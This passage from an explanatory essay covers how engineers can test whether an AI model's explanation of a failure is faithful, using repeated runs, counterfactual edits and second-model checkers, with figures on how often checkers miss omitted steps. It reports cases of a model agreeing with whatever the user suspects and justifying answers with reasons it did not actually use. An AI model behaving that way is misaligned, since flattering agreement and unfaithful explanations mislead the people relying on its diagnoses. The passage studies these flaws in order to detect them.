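Because answers vary between runs, she needs to run each version several times. Suppose the model names the update in 18 of 20 runs with her remark and 11 of 20 without it. If the remark made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise only about 3% of the time. The remark probably affected the answer, which would make an explanation that cites only the logs incomplete.

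If the model still names the update as the cause when the logs show it happening after the failure, the order of events probably wasn't essential to its answer, even if its explanation relies on that order. However, Barez and colleagues point out that a model may reach the same conclusion by several internal routes, so one can take over when an experimenter blocks another. An unchanged answer is therefore weaker evidence than a changed one.

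The engineer could also ask the model which change to the prompt would alter its answer, then make that change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar test, which measures whether the model's proposed edit changes the answer, how small the edit is, and whether it involves the evidence that people consider relevant. The edit's size matters because replacing the whole log might change the answer without showing which entry was important.

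The two kinds of test can give different results. Suppose the old version survives the sale traffic and the new one doesn't, but the model blames whatever the engineer says she suspects. The model was right this time, though its agreement wasn't evidence for her suspicion. If she thought there was a 50% chance that the update was to blame, the model's answer shouldn't have changed that, but the test on the copy should have made her more confident.

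An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a diagnosis by copying the answer from a similar case but justifies it with textbook medical reasons. A doctor can use the textbook reasons to check the diagnosis, although these reasons might hide a systematic error in how the model makes diagnoses. Similarly, the engineers can use a list of causal links to decide what to test, regardless of its source.

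### Asking a second model to check

Engineers who lack time for these tests might ask another model to check the explanation for mistakes. Park and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same kinds of flawed explanations they had shown to people. Depending on the model, they caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the invented details, but only 30% to 68% of the missing steps. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the explanations these models wrote. GPT-5.2, whose labels mostly agreed with those of human reviewers, labeled about 56% to 68% of those explanations as having missing steps.

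Repeating the check had limited benefit because the checks tended to miss the same omissions. In a smaller test with five checks of each explanation, individual checks caught 28.4% of the missing steps, and the five together caught 42%. If their misses had been independent, the five would have caught about 81%.

More specific instructions helped more but also led to more false alarms. The last column of the table shows the chance that an explanation is missing a step when the checker reports no problem, assuming that 60% of all explanations are missing one.

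| Instruction to the checker | Missing steps caught | False alarms on sound explanations | Chance of a missing step after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for any error | 31% | 20% | 56% |
| Look for listed types of error | 79% | 20% | 28% |
| Look for missing steps in particular | 90% | 50% | 23% |

When the checker is given the general instruction, a report of no errors hardly changes the odds that the explanation is sound. Asking specifically about missing steps makes the checker only slightly less likely to overlook one than giving it a list of error types does, and it then objects to half of the sound explanations.

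Missing steps were the hardest flaw for both people and all six models to detect in these experiments, which suggests that a second model is least useful for finding the flaw that engineers most need help with. The experiments did not measure how often two different models overlook the same missing step in the same explanation, but models can give the same wrong answer, as they often did on the Colombian law questions.

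The engineers can get a more independent second opinion by giving the other model the logs, without the first model's explanation or the engineer's remark, and asking for its own diagnosis. They can then ask it for the best arguments for and against the first diagnosis. Both models will also need the sales calendar, which isn't in the logs.
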